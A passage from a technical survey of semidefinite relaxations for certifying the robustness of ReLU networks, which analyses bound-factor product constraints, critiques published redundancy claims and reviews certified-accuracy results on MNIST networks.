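The same method works when x and y are the same variable. The product (x − l)(u − x) ≥ 0 is then the squared bound, which the base relaxation already contains. The other two products, (x − l)² ≥ 0 and (u − x)² ≥ 0, add nothing because, as Anstreicher notes, semidefiniteness already implies the square of any linear inequality. If the linear expression is cᵀv, where v is the vector of variables with its leading 1, then its lifted square is cᵀPc, which is nonnegative for every positive semidefinite P.

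Other linear inequalities can serve as factors too. Charbonneau, Hu and Sotirov (2026), in *Box-Cone Representations of Bound-Factor RLT Constraints in Semidefinite Relaxations*, study products of an inequality with the bounds of a variable. If t ≥ 0 is the slack of the inequality, meaning the distance by which it holds, and y lies in [0, 1], then the products ty ≥ 0 and t(1 − y) ≥ 0 become

0 ≤ P[ty] ≤ P[t].

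Adding the two products gives t ≥ 0, so the original inequality is no longer needed once both products are in the problem. *Tight semidefinite programming relaxations for sparse box-constrained quadratic programs* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which multiplying bound factors from d different variables gives the level-d inequalities, and each level implies the one below it. The four inequalities in the table are level two. Level three needs products of three variables, for which the lifted matrix has no entries.

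### Two variables between 0 and 1

Let x and y both lie in [0, 1], with averages P[x] = 1/2 and P[y] = 1/4. In a true run with x = 1/2 and y = 1/4, the product xy is 1/8. How far from 1/8 can P[xy] be in the relaxation?

Semidefiniteness limits the distance through the squares:

|P[xy] − P[x]P[y]| ≤ √((P[x²] − P[x]²)(P[y²] − P[y]²)).

The squared bounds allow P[x²] up to 1/2 and P[y²] up to 1/4. The right-hand side is then √(1/4 × 3/16), or about 0.217. The four product constraints give simpler limits: P[xy] ≥ 0, P[xy] ≥ −1/4, P[xy] ≤ 1/2 and P[xy] ≤ 1/4.

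| Constraints | Lowest P[xy] | Highest P[xy] |
|---|---|---|
| Semidefiniteness and squared bounds | −0.09 | 0.34 |
| Four product constraints | 0 | 0.25 |

The relaxation therefore lets the product of two nonnegative variables be negative on average. The value −0.09 comes from an equal mixture of two runs, one with x = 1 and y = −0.183, the other with x = 0 and y = 0.683. This mixture has the right averages and satisfies both squared bounds, but y is below its lower bound in the first run. Mixtures of runs that stay inside the bounds can produce every value from 0 to 0.25 and no others, so here the product constraints remove exactly the values that require out-of-range runs.

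*Stability Analysis of Recurrent Neural Networks by IQC with Copositive Mutipliers* (2022), a control theory paper, traces the weakness to the semidefinite condition itself, which can't distinguish nonnegative vectors from others in a quadratic form. Reversing the sign of one row and the matching column of a matrix leaves it positive semidefinite. The base relaxation requires each activation's average to be nonnegative, but this doesn't imply the same for products of two activations.

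*Forest Characterization of When SDP-RLT Strengthens RLT for Bilinear Terms* (Watanabe, Sato and colleagues, 2026) contains a lemma that generalizes this comparison. For variables in [0, 1], the product constraints let P[xy] exceed xy by at most the smaller of x(1 − y) and y(1 − x), where x and y outside the brackets stand for the averages. In the example, these two numbers are 3/8 and 1/8. Semidefiniteness with the largest permitted squares allows an excess of up to their geometric mean, √(3/64). The smaller of two nonnegative numbers never exceeds their geometric mean, so the product limit is at least as tight. The same holds for the lower limits, with the numbers xy and (1 − x)(1 − y). The two upper limits coincide only if x = y or one average is 0 or 1, and the two lower limits coincide only if x + y = 1 or one average is 0 or 1.

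### Why products do not replace semidefiniteness

The lemma concerns a single pair whose squares are as large as the bounds allow. When the squares are smaller, the semidefinite interval shrinks, and if each square equals the square of its average, P[xy] must equal xy. The product constraints don't depend on the squares.

Anstreicher measured the effect of combining product constraints with semidefiniteness for two variables in [0, 1]. The product constraints, including those of each variable with itself, confine x, y, P[x²], P[y²] and P[xy] to a region of volume 1/60. Adding semidefiniteness cuts that volume by exactly three quarters, to 1/240. The size of the reduction depends on the averages of x and y. When both are 1/2, one ninth of the volume for the three product entries remains, but when they are 0.01 and 0.1, about 79% remains. Anstreicher also cites a proof that, for two variables,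 the combined constraints describe exactly the mixtures of points in the box, so no convex relaxation can be tighter.

For problems with more variables, Watanabe and colleagues draw a graph with one node per variable and an edge for each product that the problem uses, and let the squares take any value up to their bounds. They prove that semidefiniteness adds something to the product constraints if and only if the graph contains a cycle. Two adjacent fully connected layers with at least two neurons each form cycles, because every neuron in one layer is joined to every neuron in the other. For two groups of r variables joined in this way, they construct an objective for which the bound from products alone is more than √(r/2) times the bound with semidefiniteness added. For r = 100, this factor is about 7. The result concerns variables in a box, without ReLU constraints, but it suggests that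 a network verifier should not drop semidefiniteness in favour of products.

Anstreicher's experiments support combining product constraints with semidefiniteness. On 15 nonconvex quadratic problems with 30 variables in [0, 1], the average gap to the true optimum was 76.94% with product constraints alone and 5.58% with semidefiniteness and squared bounds. Combining all of these constraints reduced the average gap to 0.41%, and on eight of the problems the gap was zero to two decimal places. Each separate relaxation took about one second, while the combined one took more than 200 seconds.

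### A proof that product constraints only add time

Ma and Sojoudi describe RLT as the most effective source of cuts for semidefinite relaxations in general, but argue that for neural networks the base relaxation already implies every cut RLT could add.

Their argument starts from a count of the linear constraints on a layer with inputs x and outputs z. They list two, z ≥ 0 and z ≥ Wx, with the biases absorbed into the activations. Multiplying these in pairs gives three kinds of products. Ma and Sojoudi regard all but one as already present, and that one multiplies the ReLU slack s = z − Wx by itself:

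(z − Wx)(z − Wx)ᵀ ≥ 0.

They keep only the diagonal of this matrix, arguing that the other entries do not appear in the original quadratic problem. In Proposition 1, they use a generalised Schur complement to prove that the base relaxation implies the diagonal inequalities, and they conclude that RLT cuts would increase computing time without reducing the relaxation gap.

The proposition is correct but covers very little. Each diagonal entry is the square of one neuron's slack, so it has the form cᵀPc, and semidefiniteness makes it nonnegative without any property of ReLU. Only products of two different neurons' slacks could add information, and the argument discards them.

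The count of linear constraints also omits the bounds l ≤ x ≤ u. The base relaxation imposes them in squared form, but they are linear inequalities and can be used as factors in products. Three of the four products for a pair of bounded variables use at least one upper bound. Ma and Sojoudi's argument includes none of these three, so their conclusion goes well beyond what they prove.

Discarding entries because the quadratic problem does not use them is also a mistake, since semidefiniteness connects every entry of P to the others. A single neuron z = ReLU(x − y), with both inputs in [0, 1], is enough to show this. Its ReLU equation is P[z²] = P[xz] − P[yz]. The entry P[xy] appears neither there nor in the squared bounds nor in the objective. But the limit on a single neuron's output, derived earlier from the spherical cap, depends on the average square of its input:

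z ≤ (x − y + √P[(x − y)²]) / 2, where P[(x − y)²] = P[x²] + P[y²] − 2P[xy].

At x = 1/2 and y = 1/4, the relaxation without product constraints allows P[xy] = −0.09, so P[(x − y)²] can reach 0.93 and z can reach 0.608. Adding the constraint P[xy] ≥ 0 lowers these limits to 0.75 and 0.558. The triangle inequality doesn't help, because it allows z up to 0.625. The highest average output of any mixture of true runs is 0.5, so the product constraint removes nearly half of the excess over 0.5. Both relaxed regions are convex, and the one with the product constraint is strictly smaller, so the constraint strictly improves the bound for some linear objective.

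### The products that Lan and colleagues add

Lan and colleagues start from the layer relaxation and add product constraints to each of its small matrices. They prove in Theorem 1 that the result is never looser than the layer relaxation. This doesn't by itself contradict Ma and Sojoudi, because adding any valid constraint guarantees it. The evidence that the result is actually tighter comes from plots of small feasible regions and from experiments, where adding some of the new constraints raised certified accuracy on the 6×100 network from 75% to 90%.

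They consider three groups of products. Here x is an activation in one layer and z an activation in the next, each with lower bound l and upper bound u.

The first group limits products within a layer. For two activations x_a and x_b, multiplying x_a ≥ 0 by the two bounds on x_b gives

l_b P[x_a] ≤ P[x_a x_b] ≤ u_b P[x_a].

Another group of products combines bounds from adjacent layers. Lan and colleagues use three of the four products for a pair of bounded variables: (z − l_z)(x − l_x), (z − l_z)(u_x − x), and (u_z − z)(x − l_x). They omit the fourth, (u_z − z)(u_x − x) ≥ 0, which is not redundant in general. For example, if two variables x and y in [0, 1] both have average 3/4, semidefiniteness and the squared bounds allow P[xy] as low as 3/8, and the three listed products allow any value down to 0. The missing product raises the lower limit to 1/2.

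The last group uses the inequalities that define each ReLU. The ReLU slack s is the output minus the neuron's input, and the triangle slack t is how far the output lies below the triangle inequality's line. Both are nonnegative on every run. Lan and colleagues consider products of ReLU slacks with each other, triangle slacks with each other, and triangle slacks with outputs.

These products all stay within one layer or join two adjacent layers, so they preserve the split into small matrices. The same-layer constraints require x_a ≥ 0, which holds for ReLU outputs but not necessarily for pixels. Lan and colleagues define the lower bound of a pixel as its clean value minus ε, which is negative for a black pixel. If ε = 0.1 and two black pixels both move to −0.1, their product is 0.01 but u_b x_a is −0.01, so the upper constraint fails on a permitted input. A verifier can avoid this by restricting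 pixels to their valid range or by using x_a − l_a as the factor instead of x_a. The published experiments used only adjacent-layer products, which are built from proper bound factors and hold for any signs.

Lan and colleagues then make four observations about which products are worth adding:

1. Their same-layer and adjacent-layer products imply a simpler set of limits, in which each product lies between one activation times the lower bound of the other and the same activation times the upper bound.
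2. Semidefiniteness and the squared bounds already imply the lower half of the same-layer constraints, l_b P[x_a] ≤ P[x_a x_b], and the squared bounds imply the diagonal of the upper half.
3. The existing constraints already imply the products of ReLU slacks with each other and of triangle slacks with each other.
4. The products of triangle slacks with outputs can tighten the relaxation, but only where they involve two different neurons.

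Observation 1 holds if all lower bounds are nonnegative. For example, multiplying the two lower-bound factors gives P[xz] ≥ l_x P[z] + l_z (P[x] − l_x). The last term is nonnegative, so P[xz] ≥ l_x P[z]. The simpler limits therefore need not be added separately.

### Checking the redundancy claims entry by entry

Observations 2 and 3 treat whole matrices of inequalities as redundant. The diagonal entries, which involve one neuron twice, need a separate check from the off-diagonal entries, which involve two different neurons.

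The diagonal claims hold. In the lower half of the same-layer constraints, semidefiniteness gives P[x²] ≥ P[x]², and P[x]² ≥ l P[x] because P[x] ≥ l ≥ 0. In the upper half, the squared bound is u P[x] − l(u − P[x]), which is at least as strong as P[x²] ≤ u P[x] because l(u − P[x]) ≥ 0. The diagonals in Observation 3 are squares.

In Observation 4, the diagonal multiplies a neuron's triangle slack by its own output. For a neuron with input x in [−1, 1], the slack is t = (x + 1)/2 − z, and

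zt = (1/2) z(1 − z) − (1/2) z(z − x).

The squared output bound makes the first term nonnegative, and the ReLU equation makes the second zero. Lan and colleagues attribute the result to the ReLU equation alone, but for an unstable neuron it also requires the squared output bound, which their layer relaxation includes in every layer.

A network with two pixels and two neurons can test the off-diagonal entries. Pixel p_j lies in [0, 1] and feeds only neuron j, which has input x_j = 2p_j − 1 in [−1, 1] and output z_j in [0, 1]. Two numbers, r_1 and r_2, equal 0.683 and −0.183 in one run and swap values in a second, equally likely run. Across the runs, r_1 and r_2 each average 1/4, as do their squares, and the product r_1 r_2 is −1/8 in each run.

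Setting both outputs and inputs equal to these numbers, z_j = x_j = r_j, satisfies every constraint of the layer relaxation. The outputs are nonnegative on average and equal to the inputs, so the ReLU constraints hold. The squared output bound holds with equality, and the triangle inequality requires only that 1/4 ≤ 5/8. But P[z_1 z_2] is −1/8, which violates the lower half of the same-layer constraints. Similar mixtures violate the off-diagonal entries of the other products:

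| Product of two different neurons | Verdict of Lan and colleagues | Values in the mixture | Average product |
|---|---|---|---|
| z_1 z_2 ≥ 0 | Redundant | z_1 = x_1 = r_1, z_2 = x_2 = r_2 | −1/8 |
| z_1 (1 − z_2) ≥ 0 | Useful | z_1 = x_1 = r_1, z_2 = x_2 = 1 − r_2 | −1/8 |
| s_1 s_2 ≥ 0 | Redundant | x_1 = −r_1, x_2 = −r_2, z_1 = z_2 = 0 | −1/8 |
| t_1 t_2 ≥ 0 | Redundant | z_1 = x_1 = 1 − r_1, z_2 = x_2 = 1 − r_2 | −1/32 |
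| t_1 z_2 ≥ 0 | Useful | z_1 = x_1 = 1 − r_1, z_2 = x_2 = r_2 | −1/16 |

All five mixtures satisfy the layer relaxation, so the relaxation implies none of these products. Observation 4 is right about the off-diagonal entries, but Observations 2 and 3 are wrong.

The error in Observation 3 may come from confusing two meanings of a matrix inequality. If (z − Wx − b)(z − Wx − b)ᵀ ≥ 0 means that the lifted matrix is positive semidefinite, then P ⪰ 0 implies it. RLT instead requires every entry to be nonnegative, and a positive semidefinite matrix can have negative off-diagonal entries. Brown and colleagues distinguish the two cases by calling the product of an inequality with itself "self-quadratic" and the product of two different inequalities "cross-quadratic".

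These mistakes do not make any certificate unsound, but they leave the relaxation of Lan and colleagues weaker than it could be. The mixture with P[z_1 z_2] = −1/8 also satisfies every product constraint they decided to keep, so adding all of them would not restore the one they discarded based on Observation 2. A later approach restores it by requiring every pairwise product to be nonnegative.

One more family is missing from their list, namely the product of one neuron's output with another's ReLU slack, z_1 s_2 ≥ 0. The layer relaxation does not imply it either. With z_1 = x_1 = r_1, z_2 = 0 and x_2 = −r_2, the average of z_1 s_2 is −1/8. The verifier of Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas contains a weaker form of this constraint. *Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks* (2025) writes it as

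(z_2 − z_1)(z_2 − z_1 − (x_2 − x_1)) ≤ 0,

which holds because ReLU never decreases and never rises faster than its input. In terms of the slacks, the left-hand side is (z_2 − z_1)(s_2 − s_1). Since z_1 s_1 and z_2 s_2 are zero, the inequality reduces to z_1 s_2 + z_2 s_1 ≥ 0. Brown and colleagues list the two terms as separate constraints, but the expansion gives only their sum.

These coupling constraints narrowed the gap on small random networks in 2019. A year later, Ma and Sojoudi concluded that product constraints could not help.

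The number of products grows quickly. Anstreicher counts n(2n + 3) linear constraints for n bounded variables, including the original bounds, and 2kn + k(k − 1)/2 more for k additional inequalities. Two adjacent layers of 100 neurons have n = 200 bounded variables, and each neuron in the later layer adds a ReLU inequality and a triangle inequality, so k is also 200. Multiplying every pair then gives about 180,000 constraints. Lan and colleagues keep 49,800 for these two layers, and 868,872 for an input layer of 784 pixels followed by a layer of 100 neurons.

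### Testing whether a proposed product is implied

A product constraint ab ≥ 0 is worth considering only if the current relaxation does not already imply it. The following steps determine whether it does, starting with the easiest.

1. Check that a and b are nonnegative on every permitted run, including runs with negative pixels. If they are the same expression, or positive multiples of each other, the product is a square and semidefiniteness implies it.

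2. Look for an identity that proves ab ≥ 0 from the existing constraints, as the formula for zt does. Such an identity proves redundancy for every network with those constraints.

3. Look for a small mixture of runs that satisfies every existing constraint on average but makes the average of ab negative. At least one run must break a bound or a ReLU inequality, since otherwise ab would be nonnegative in all of them. The numbers 0.683 and −0.183 are a convenient starting point for variables in [0, 1].

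4. If neither search succeeds, minimise the lifted product P[ab] over the relaxation without the proposed constraint. A nonnegative minimum means that the relaxation implies the product. A clearly negative one means that it doesn't, and the solver's matrix is the counterexample. Values within the solver's tolerance of zero are inconclusive.

For two variables in [0, 1] with only semidefiniteness and the squared bounds, the minimum of P[xy] is −1/8, at P[x] = P[y] = 1/4. The multipliers give the matching proof:

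xy + 1/8 = (1/2) x(1 − x) + (1/2) y(1 − y) + (1/2)(x + y − 1/2)².

The last step requires solving one semidefinite program per product. *Identifying Redundant Linear Constraints in Systems of Linear Matrix Inequality Constraints* notes that deciding whether a whole matrix inequality is redundant is NP-complete in general, but a lifted product is a single linear inequality. Testing each of 49,800 products on a full network would still take far longer than verifying the network, so it makes more sense to test each type of product once on a network with two or three neurons.

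A product that passes this test may still leave the bound unchanged. One can check by solving the verification problem without the product and then evaluating the product at the optimal matrix. If that matrix already satisfies the constraint, adding the constraint cannot change the bound, because the matrix remains feasible and optimal. If the matrix violates the constraint, the bound may improve, but not if another optimal matrix satisfies the constraint.

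Anstreicher tested the problem of placing n points in a unit square as far apart as possible, and found that adding all the product constraints did not change the semidefinite bound for any n from 2 to 50. The bound on the smallest squared distance was 1 + 1/(n − 1) to within numerical precision in every case. For neural networks, *Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks* proves that, under certain conditions, the verifier of Fazlyab and colleagues is exact even without its coupling constraints, so adding them cannot improve the bound in those cases.

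## Choosing how many product constraints to add

On a network like 6×100, the product constraints outnumber the neurons by hundreds to one, and many of them may leave the bound unchanged. Lan and colleagues therefore add them in rounds. Their algorithm uses only products that join adjacent layers, starts with those involving the largest weights, and adds more only if the certificate fails.

### Adding cuts in rounds

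Each pair of an activation x and a neuron output z in the next layer gives three cuts, which come from multiplying the bounds on x and z. The user chooses an increasing list of fractions, such as 10% and 20%. For each wrong label, the algorithm then works as follows:

1. For every neuron, sort the activations of the previous layer by the absolute value of their weight into that neuron, largest first.
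2. Take the next fraction p from the list. If the previous layer has n activations, select the first pn in each neuron's order, rounded down.
3. Add the three cuts for each selected pair to the layer relaxation and solve it.
4. Stop if the bound is positive. Otherwise return to step 2, until the list runs out.

For example, a neuron with incoming weights 0.9, −0.05, −0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 gets cuts for the first and third activations when p is 40%. All neurons in a layer get the same number of cuts, even if some have much smaller weights than others.

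Lan and colleagues leave out same-layer products because they have no way to rank them. A weight shows how strongly an activation affects a neuron in the next layer, but no single parameter clearly shows how two neurons in the same layer interact.

The bound cannot fall from one round to the next. The order stays the same and the fractions increase, so each round keeps all the earlier cuts and adds new ones, and adding cuts cannot loosen the relaxation. Lan and colleagues state this as Theorem 2. The argument holds for any fixed order but would fail if the algorithm dropped old cuts.

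### Why large weights go first

The reason for the ordering is visible in the ReLU equation. For a neuron with output z, incoming weights w_j and bias b, the equation is

P[z²] = Σ_j w_j P[x_j z] + b P[z].

An error of δ in P[x_j z] changes the right-hand side by |w_j|δ. P[z²] in turn limits P[z], because semidefiniteness requires P[z]² ≤ P[z²]. A cut on a product with a tiny weight therefore has little direct effect on P[z], even if it removes a large error in the product.

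Lan and colleagues illustrate this with the neuron z = ReLU(0.5x_1 − x_2 + 0.1), where both inputs lie in [0, 1]. In their plots, cuts on P[x_2 z] alone, whose input has the larger weight in magnitude, give nearly the same relaxed region as cuts on both products.

Both inputs in this example have the same range, but in general the range matters too. The slack that semidefiniteness leaves in P[x_j z] grows with the width u_j − l_j, so |w_j|(u_j − l_j) would be a more natural score. For pixels the two scores give the same order, because every pixel has a range of width 2ε. In hidden layers the orders can differ. An activation with weight 0.1 and range [0, 10] scores 1, while one with weight 0.5 and range [0, 1] scores 0.5, but the published rule ranks the second one higher.

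The order also ignores the image and the wrong label, so one sort serves every verification problem on the network. However, the algorithm may add cuts that the last optimal matrix already satisfies. Checking for these before each round would take little computation, but Lan and colleagues neither test this alternative nor compare their order with a random one. The evidence for ranking by weight is therefore limited to the argument above and the two-input example.

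### Random networks and the first 20%

In their first experiment, Lan and colleagues varied the fraction of cuts from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points, using random networks with two inputs and two outputs. Four networks had 4, 6, 8 and 10 hidden layers of 15 neurons each. Another four had three layers, with 10, 15, 50 or 100 neurons per hidden layer. For each network, they computed a region containing every output the network can produce from a given input set, and measured how much the cuts shrank this region relative to the layer relaxation.

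The layer relaxation became looser with depth, and the same fraction of cuts improved it more on deeper networks. On every network, the first 20% of the cuts produced most of the tightening. Each further step tightened the region less and increased the runtime more. Results were similar across network widths. Lan and colleagues conclude that 20% may be enough for a considerable gain in precision.

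The gain from the first 20% comes entirely from products between hidden layers, where each neuron gets cuts for 3 of its 15 incoming activations. The network has only two inputs, so 20% of the first layer's products rounds down to zero, and the algorithm adds no cuts on the inputs until the fraction reaches 50%. The experiment therefore provides no evidence about how quickly the benefit declines for cuts involving pixels, which make up about two thirds of the selected cuts on a digit network such as 6×100.

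The measurements also do not include the true output region. When the curve flattens after 20%, the relaxation may be close to exact, or it may still have a large gap that adjacent-layer products cannot close.

### Certified accuracy on handwritten digits

The second experiment used the first 100 MNIST test images and two rounds, with 10% and then 20% of the cuts. In the table, the number before each arrow is for the layer relaxation alone, and the number after it is for the same relaxation with product cuts. The two middle columns give certified accuracy with bounds from interval arithmetic and with the tighter bounds from symbolic propagation.

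| Network | Attack accuracy | Interval arithmetic | Symbolic propagation | Solver time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP-Adv | 94% | 80% → 88% | 91% → 94% | 2,164 → 3,622 s |
| MLP-LP | 80% | 80% → 80% | 80% → 80% | 145 → 159 s |
| MLP-SDP | 84% | 80% → 84% | 84% → 84% | 4,373 → 11,141 s |
| 6×100 | 91% | 60% → 82% | 75% → 90% | 1,900 → 3,297 s |
| 9×100 | 86% | 22% → 56% | 35% → 70% | 7,119 → 10,800 s |

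With symbolic propagation, the layer relaxation left a gap between certified accuracy and attack accuracy of 16 points on 6×100 and 51 points on 9×100. The cuts closed 15 of the 16 points (94%) and 35 of the 51 (69%). With interval arithmetic, they closed 71% of the gap on 6×100 and 53% on 9×100. Attack accuracy is only an upper limit on what can be certified, so the cuts may have achieved a larger share of the possible improvement. Lan and colleagues do not report bounds for individual images, so the share of the relaxation gap that the cuts closed is unknown.

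The solver times come from only five images, all with interval arithmetic, so they should be compared with the rise from 60% to 82% on 6×100 and from 22% to 56% on 9×100, not with the higher figures for symbolic propagation. Time per image rose by 74% on 6×100 and 52% on 9×100. If the five images are typical, each additional certificate took about 1.7 hours of extra solver time on 6×100 and 2.9 hours on 9×100, counting the extra time on every correctly classified image.

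Part of this time was avoidable because the list of fractions started at 10%, so the solver handled the cuts even on images that the layer relaxation can certify without them. On MLP-SDP with symbolic propagation, the layer relaxation already matches the attack accuracy, so no cut can add a certificate. Starting the list at 0% would avoid solving with cuts on images that don't need them, but the remaining images would need one more solve.

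The experiment does not test the 20% finding on trained networks. Lan and colleagues do not report how many images needed the second round or what happens beyond 20%.

### How much came from better bounds

On 6×100, better bounds and cuts together took the layer relaxation from 60% to 90%. Better bounds alone took it to 75%, and cuts alone took it to 82%. The combined gain of 30 points is less than the 37-point sum of the separate gains, so either change alone was enough for some images.

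| Network | Better bounds alone | Cuts alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP-Adv | +11 | +8 | +14 |
| 6×100 | +15 | +22 | +30 |
| 9×100 | +13 | +34 | +48 |

Adding cuts helped more than tightening the bounds on the deeper networks, but less on MLP-Adv. On 9×100, the two gains hardly overlapped, possibly because the cuts are products of the bounds, so tighter bounds also strengthen each cut. Tighter bounds do not enlarge the semidefinite program, and can shrink it by revealing more inactive neurons, so it makes sense to improve the bounds first.

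The interval arithmetic figures for the layer relaxation are less certain than the others because their stated source, a table published by Batten and colleagues, contains only the results for symbolic propagation. The source of the comparison from 75% to 90% is clearer.

Lan and colleagues also compare their results with verifiers that do not use semidefinite programming, but several of those figures come from different images. The strongest of these verifiers on the two networks, *Beta-CROWN* (2021), splits unstable neurons into their active and inactive cases and bounds each case separately. They quote its accuracy on 1,000 images as 69.9% for 6×100 and 62.0% for 9×100. That larger set is harder, with attack accuracies of 84.2% and 82.0%, compared with 91% and 86% for the first 100 images.

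*Iteratively Enhanced Semidefinite Relaxations for Efficient Neural Network Verification* (Lan, Zheng and Lomuscio, 2023) reports a fairer comparison, with this competitor run on the first 100 images. The competitor certified 78% on 6×100 and 69% on 9×100, so the product cuts still lead by 12 points on the first network but by only one point on the second.

### Two radii for the same network

The 9×100 result has a further problem, because Batten and colleagues tested this network at ε = 0.026, but Lan and colleagues appear to give its radius as 0.015. Lan and colleagues take the attack accuracy of 86% and the baseline of 35% from Batten and colleagues. If they ran the cuts at 0.015, they solved an easier problem than the one used for the baseline, and part of the rise to 70% would be due to the smaller radius.

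An error in the text seems more likely. Lan and colleagues say they use the same radii as earlier work, which uses 0.026 for both networks with 100 neurons per layer. *PRIMA* (2021), which introduced a verifier that relaxes small groups of neurons together, lists that radius for both and 0.015 only for the networks with 200 neurons per layer. It renames the two networks 5×100 and 8×100, after their actual numbers of hidden layers. The 2023 follow-up by Lan and the same two colleagues also gives 0.026 for 9×100.

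Later results leave some doubt about the radius at which product cuts certify 70% on 9×100. At 0.026, the method in that follow-up certifies only 47%, as does the method in *A Semidefinite Relaxation Based Branch-and-Bound Method for Tight Neural Network Verification* (Lan, Brückner and Lomuscio, 2023). Neither paper's results table includes the product-cut method, so there is no direct comparison at a stated radius of 0.026. On 6×100, where the radius is not in doubt, product cuts certify 90%, against 83% and 80% for the two later methods. They may therefore be stronger on 9×100 as well, but the 6×100 result is more reliable.

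### The claim of 0% to 82%

The abstract of the 2022 paper reports an improvement from 0% to 82% on 8×1024-0.1, a network of about 10,000 nodes with seven hidden layers of 1,024 neurons, tested at radius 0.1. This improvement does not measure what the cuts added, because the 0% is the result for linear programming. Lan and colleagues timed the layer relaxation without cuts on this network, at 2,932 seconds per image compared with 5,883 with cuts, but did not report its certified accuracy.

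The same results table lists 80% for interval arithmetic alone, a method that needs no solver. Against that baseline, the improvement is 2 points. The follow-up in 2023 repeated some of the comparisons:

| Method on 8×1024-0.1 | 2022 paper | 2023 follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Linear programming | 0% | 0% |
| Interval arithmetic alone | 80% | 10% |
| Layer relaxation | not given | 83% |
| Layer relaxation with product cuts | 82% | not tested |
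| Attack accuracy | 89% | 89% |

The two baselines in the 2022 column are hard to reconcile. Lan and colleagues' linear program keeps every activation within its interval arithmetic bounds, so on the same images it should certify everything that interval arithmetic certifies. Either the figures come from different setups or the linear program failed for another reason, such as numerical problems in the solver. The 80% for interval arithmetic comes from another source, *SoK* (2020), a survey and benchmark of certified robustness. Even the 10% from the 2023 rerun should be impossible alongside 0% for linear programming if both used the same bounds. The 0% is therefore weak evidence that the network is hard to certify.

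The layer relaxation's 83% in 2023 is more informative because it used no product cuts and still certified one more image than the headline result of 82%. However, it used tighter bounds from another verifier, VeriNet, while the 82% result used interval arithmetic. The cuts may still have helped with the looser bounds, but they were not necessary for reaching about 82%.

The network is a poor test of cuts in any case because it was trained with CROWN-IBP, which favours networks on which interval arithmetic and CROWN, a fast linear bounding method, give tight results. *SoK* found that these two methods certify such networks well, while other methods often fail. *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a convolutional digit network with the same kind of training. At ε = 0.1, two verifiers certified 94.33% and 93.67% of 300 images,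 and accuracy under attack was 94.67%, so a better relaxation could certify very few additional images.

On a second large network, 8×1024-0.3, certified accuracy and attack accuracy are both 26% at radius 0.3, but this match does not show that the cuts closed the gap. Lan and colleagues took the attack figure from *SoK*, and their 2023 follow-up gives an attack accuracy of 34% for the same network. In the follow-up, the layer relaxation alone certifies 28%, again with tighter bounds.

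## Requiring every pairwise product to be nonnegative

Lan and colleagues chose their product constraints type by type and discarded one that would have helped, P[z_1 z_2] ≥ 0 for two neurons in the same layer. Brown and colleagues avoid such choices by rewriting the verification problem so that every quantity that must be nonnegative has its own row in the lifted matrix. Each product constraint then requires only that one entry of the matrix be nonnegative, so requiring this of every entry imposes all the product constraints.

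### An exact version of the problem

The formulation takes four steps:

1. Split each neuron's input x into a positive part z and a negative part s, with x = z − s. The conditions z ≥ 0, s ≥ 0 and zs = 0 make z the ReLU output, and s is then the ReLU slack z − x.
2. Give each inequality on the network's input a slack variable. For a pixel p with upper bound u, the slack is q = u − p, which must be nonnegative.
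3. Pair each linear equation with its square. If the equation is aᵀv = β, the lifted matrix must satisfy both P[aᵀv] = β and P[(aᵀv)²] = β².
4. Require the lifted matrix to be completely positive, which means that it is a sum of outer products of vectors with no negative entries.

The pairing in step 3 makes an equation aᵀv = β hold in every run of a mixture. The linear equation alone only fixes the average of aᵀv at β. The pairing also fixes the average of its square at β², so the variance is zero and aᵀv equals β in each run. Brown and colleagues prove this with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and their proof only requires the matrix to be positive semidefinite.

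Complete positivity also requires every variable to be nonnegative in every run. The slacks are then nonnegative, so each run has a permitted input. The product zs is also nonnegative in each run, and its average is zero, so it is zero in every run. Every run in the mixture is therefore a true run of the network. The average of a linear objective over true runs cannot be lower than its lowest value among them, so the minimum is exactly γ, the true worst case. The formal proof applies a 2009 theorem by Burer and requires a bounded input set.

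The problem is convex but no easier than before, because even deciding whether a matrix is completely positive is NP-hard. The reformulation moves all the difficulty into the complete positivity condition and leaves every other constraint linear.

A doubly nonnegative matrix is positive semidefinite and has no negative entries. Every completely positive matrix is doubly nonnegative. The converse holds for matrices with up to four rows but can fail for larger ones. Replacing the fourth step with this weaker condition gives the doubly nonnegative relaxation, which is an ordinary semidefinite program. A gap can appear because the product of two slacks must be nonnegative only on average, and one of the slacks may be negative in some runs.

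This relaxation is the lowest level of a hierarchy of semidefinite programs that Parrilo constructed in 2000. Higher levels approximate the completely positive matrices more closely, but the programs grow quickly.

### Why all the products follow

Brown and colleagues show in Corollary 4.2.2 that multiplying the listed inequalities together cannot tighten the doubly nonnegative relaxation. Any two of these inequalities have slacks s_i = v_i − V_iλ and s_j = v_j − V_jλ, where λ is the vector of variables. The relaxation includes both equations and their squares, so the equations hold in every run. The average of (v_i − V_iλ)(v_j − V_jλ) therefore equals the average of s_i s_j, which is the matrix entry P[s_i s_j]. The relaxation already requires that entry to be nonnegative.

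Products are redundant in the doubly nonnegative relaxation because it already contains them. It includes both the missing constraint P[z_1 z_2] ≥ 0 and s_1 s_2 ≥ 0, another product that Lan and colleagues discarded. Ma and Sojoudi reached a similar conclusion about the base relaxation, but it was wrong there.

The corollary covers only inequalities that have a slack variable and a paired equation. The basic formulation lists bounds on the network's input but no upper bounds on hidden neurons. For a hidden neuron z with upper bound u, including products with the factor u − z requires adding that factor as a new variable, along with its equation and the square of that equation. Brown and colleagues treat such bounds as optional constraints, which do not affect the exact problem but may tighten the relaxation.

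For the first hidden layer, the basic formulation already implies the triangle inequality. Suppose that interval arithmetic bounds a neuron's input x by l < 0 < u. Then u − x is a weighted sum of pixel slacks with nonnegative weights. The products of z with those slacks are nonnegative, so P[z(u − x)] ≥ 0. Since x = z − s and P[zs] = 0, this becomes

P[z²] ≤ u P[z], and in the same way P[s²] ≤ −l P[s].

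Semidefiniteness of the block for 1, z and s, in which the zs entry is zero, requires

P[z]² / P[z²] + P[s]² / P[s²] ≤ 1.

Combining these inequalities gives P[z]/u + P[s]/(−l) ≤ 1. Substituting P[s] = P[z] − P[x] and rearranging gives P[z] ≤ u(P[x] − l)/(u − l), which is the triangle inequality.

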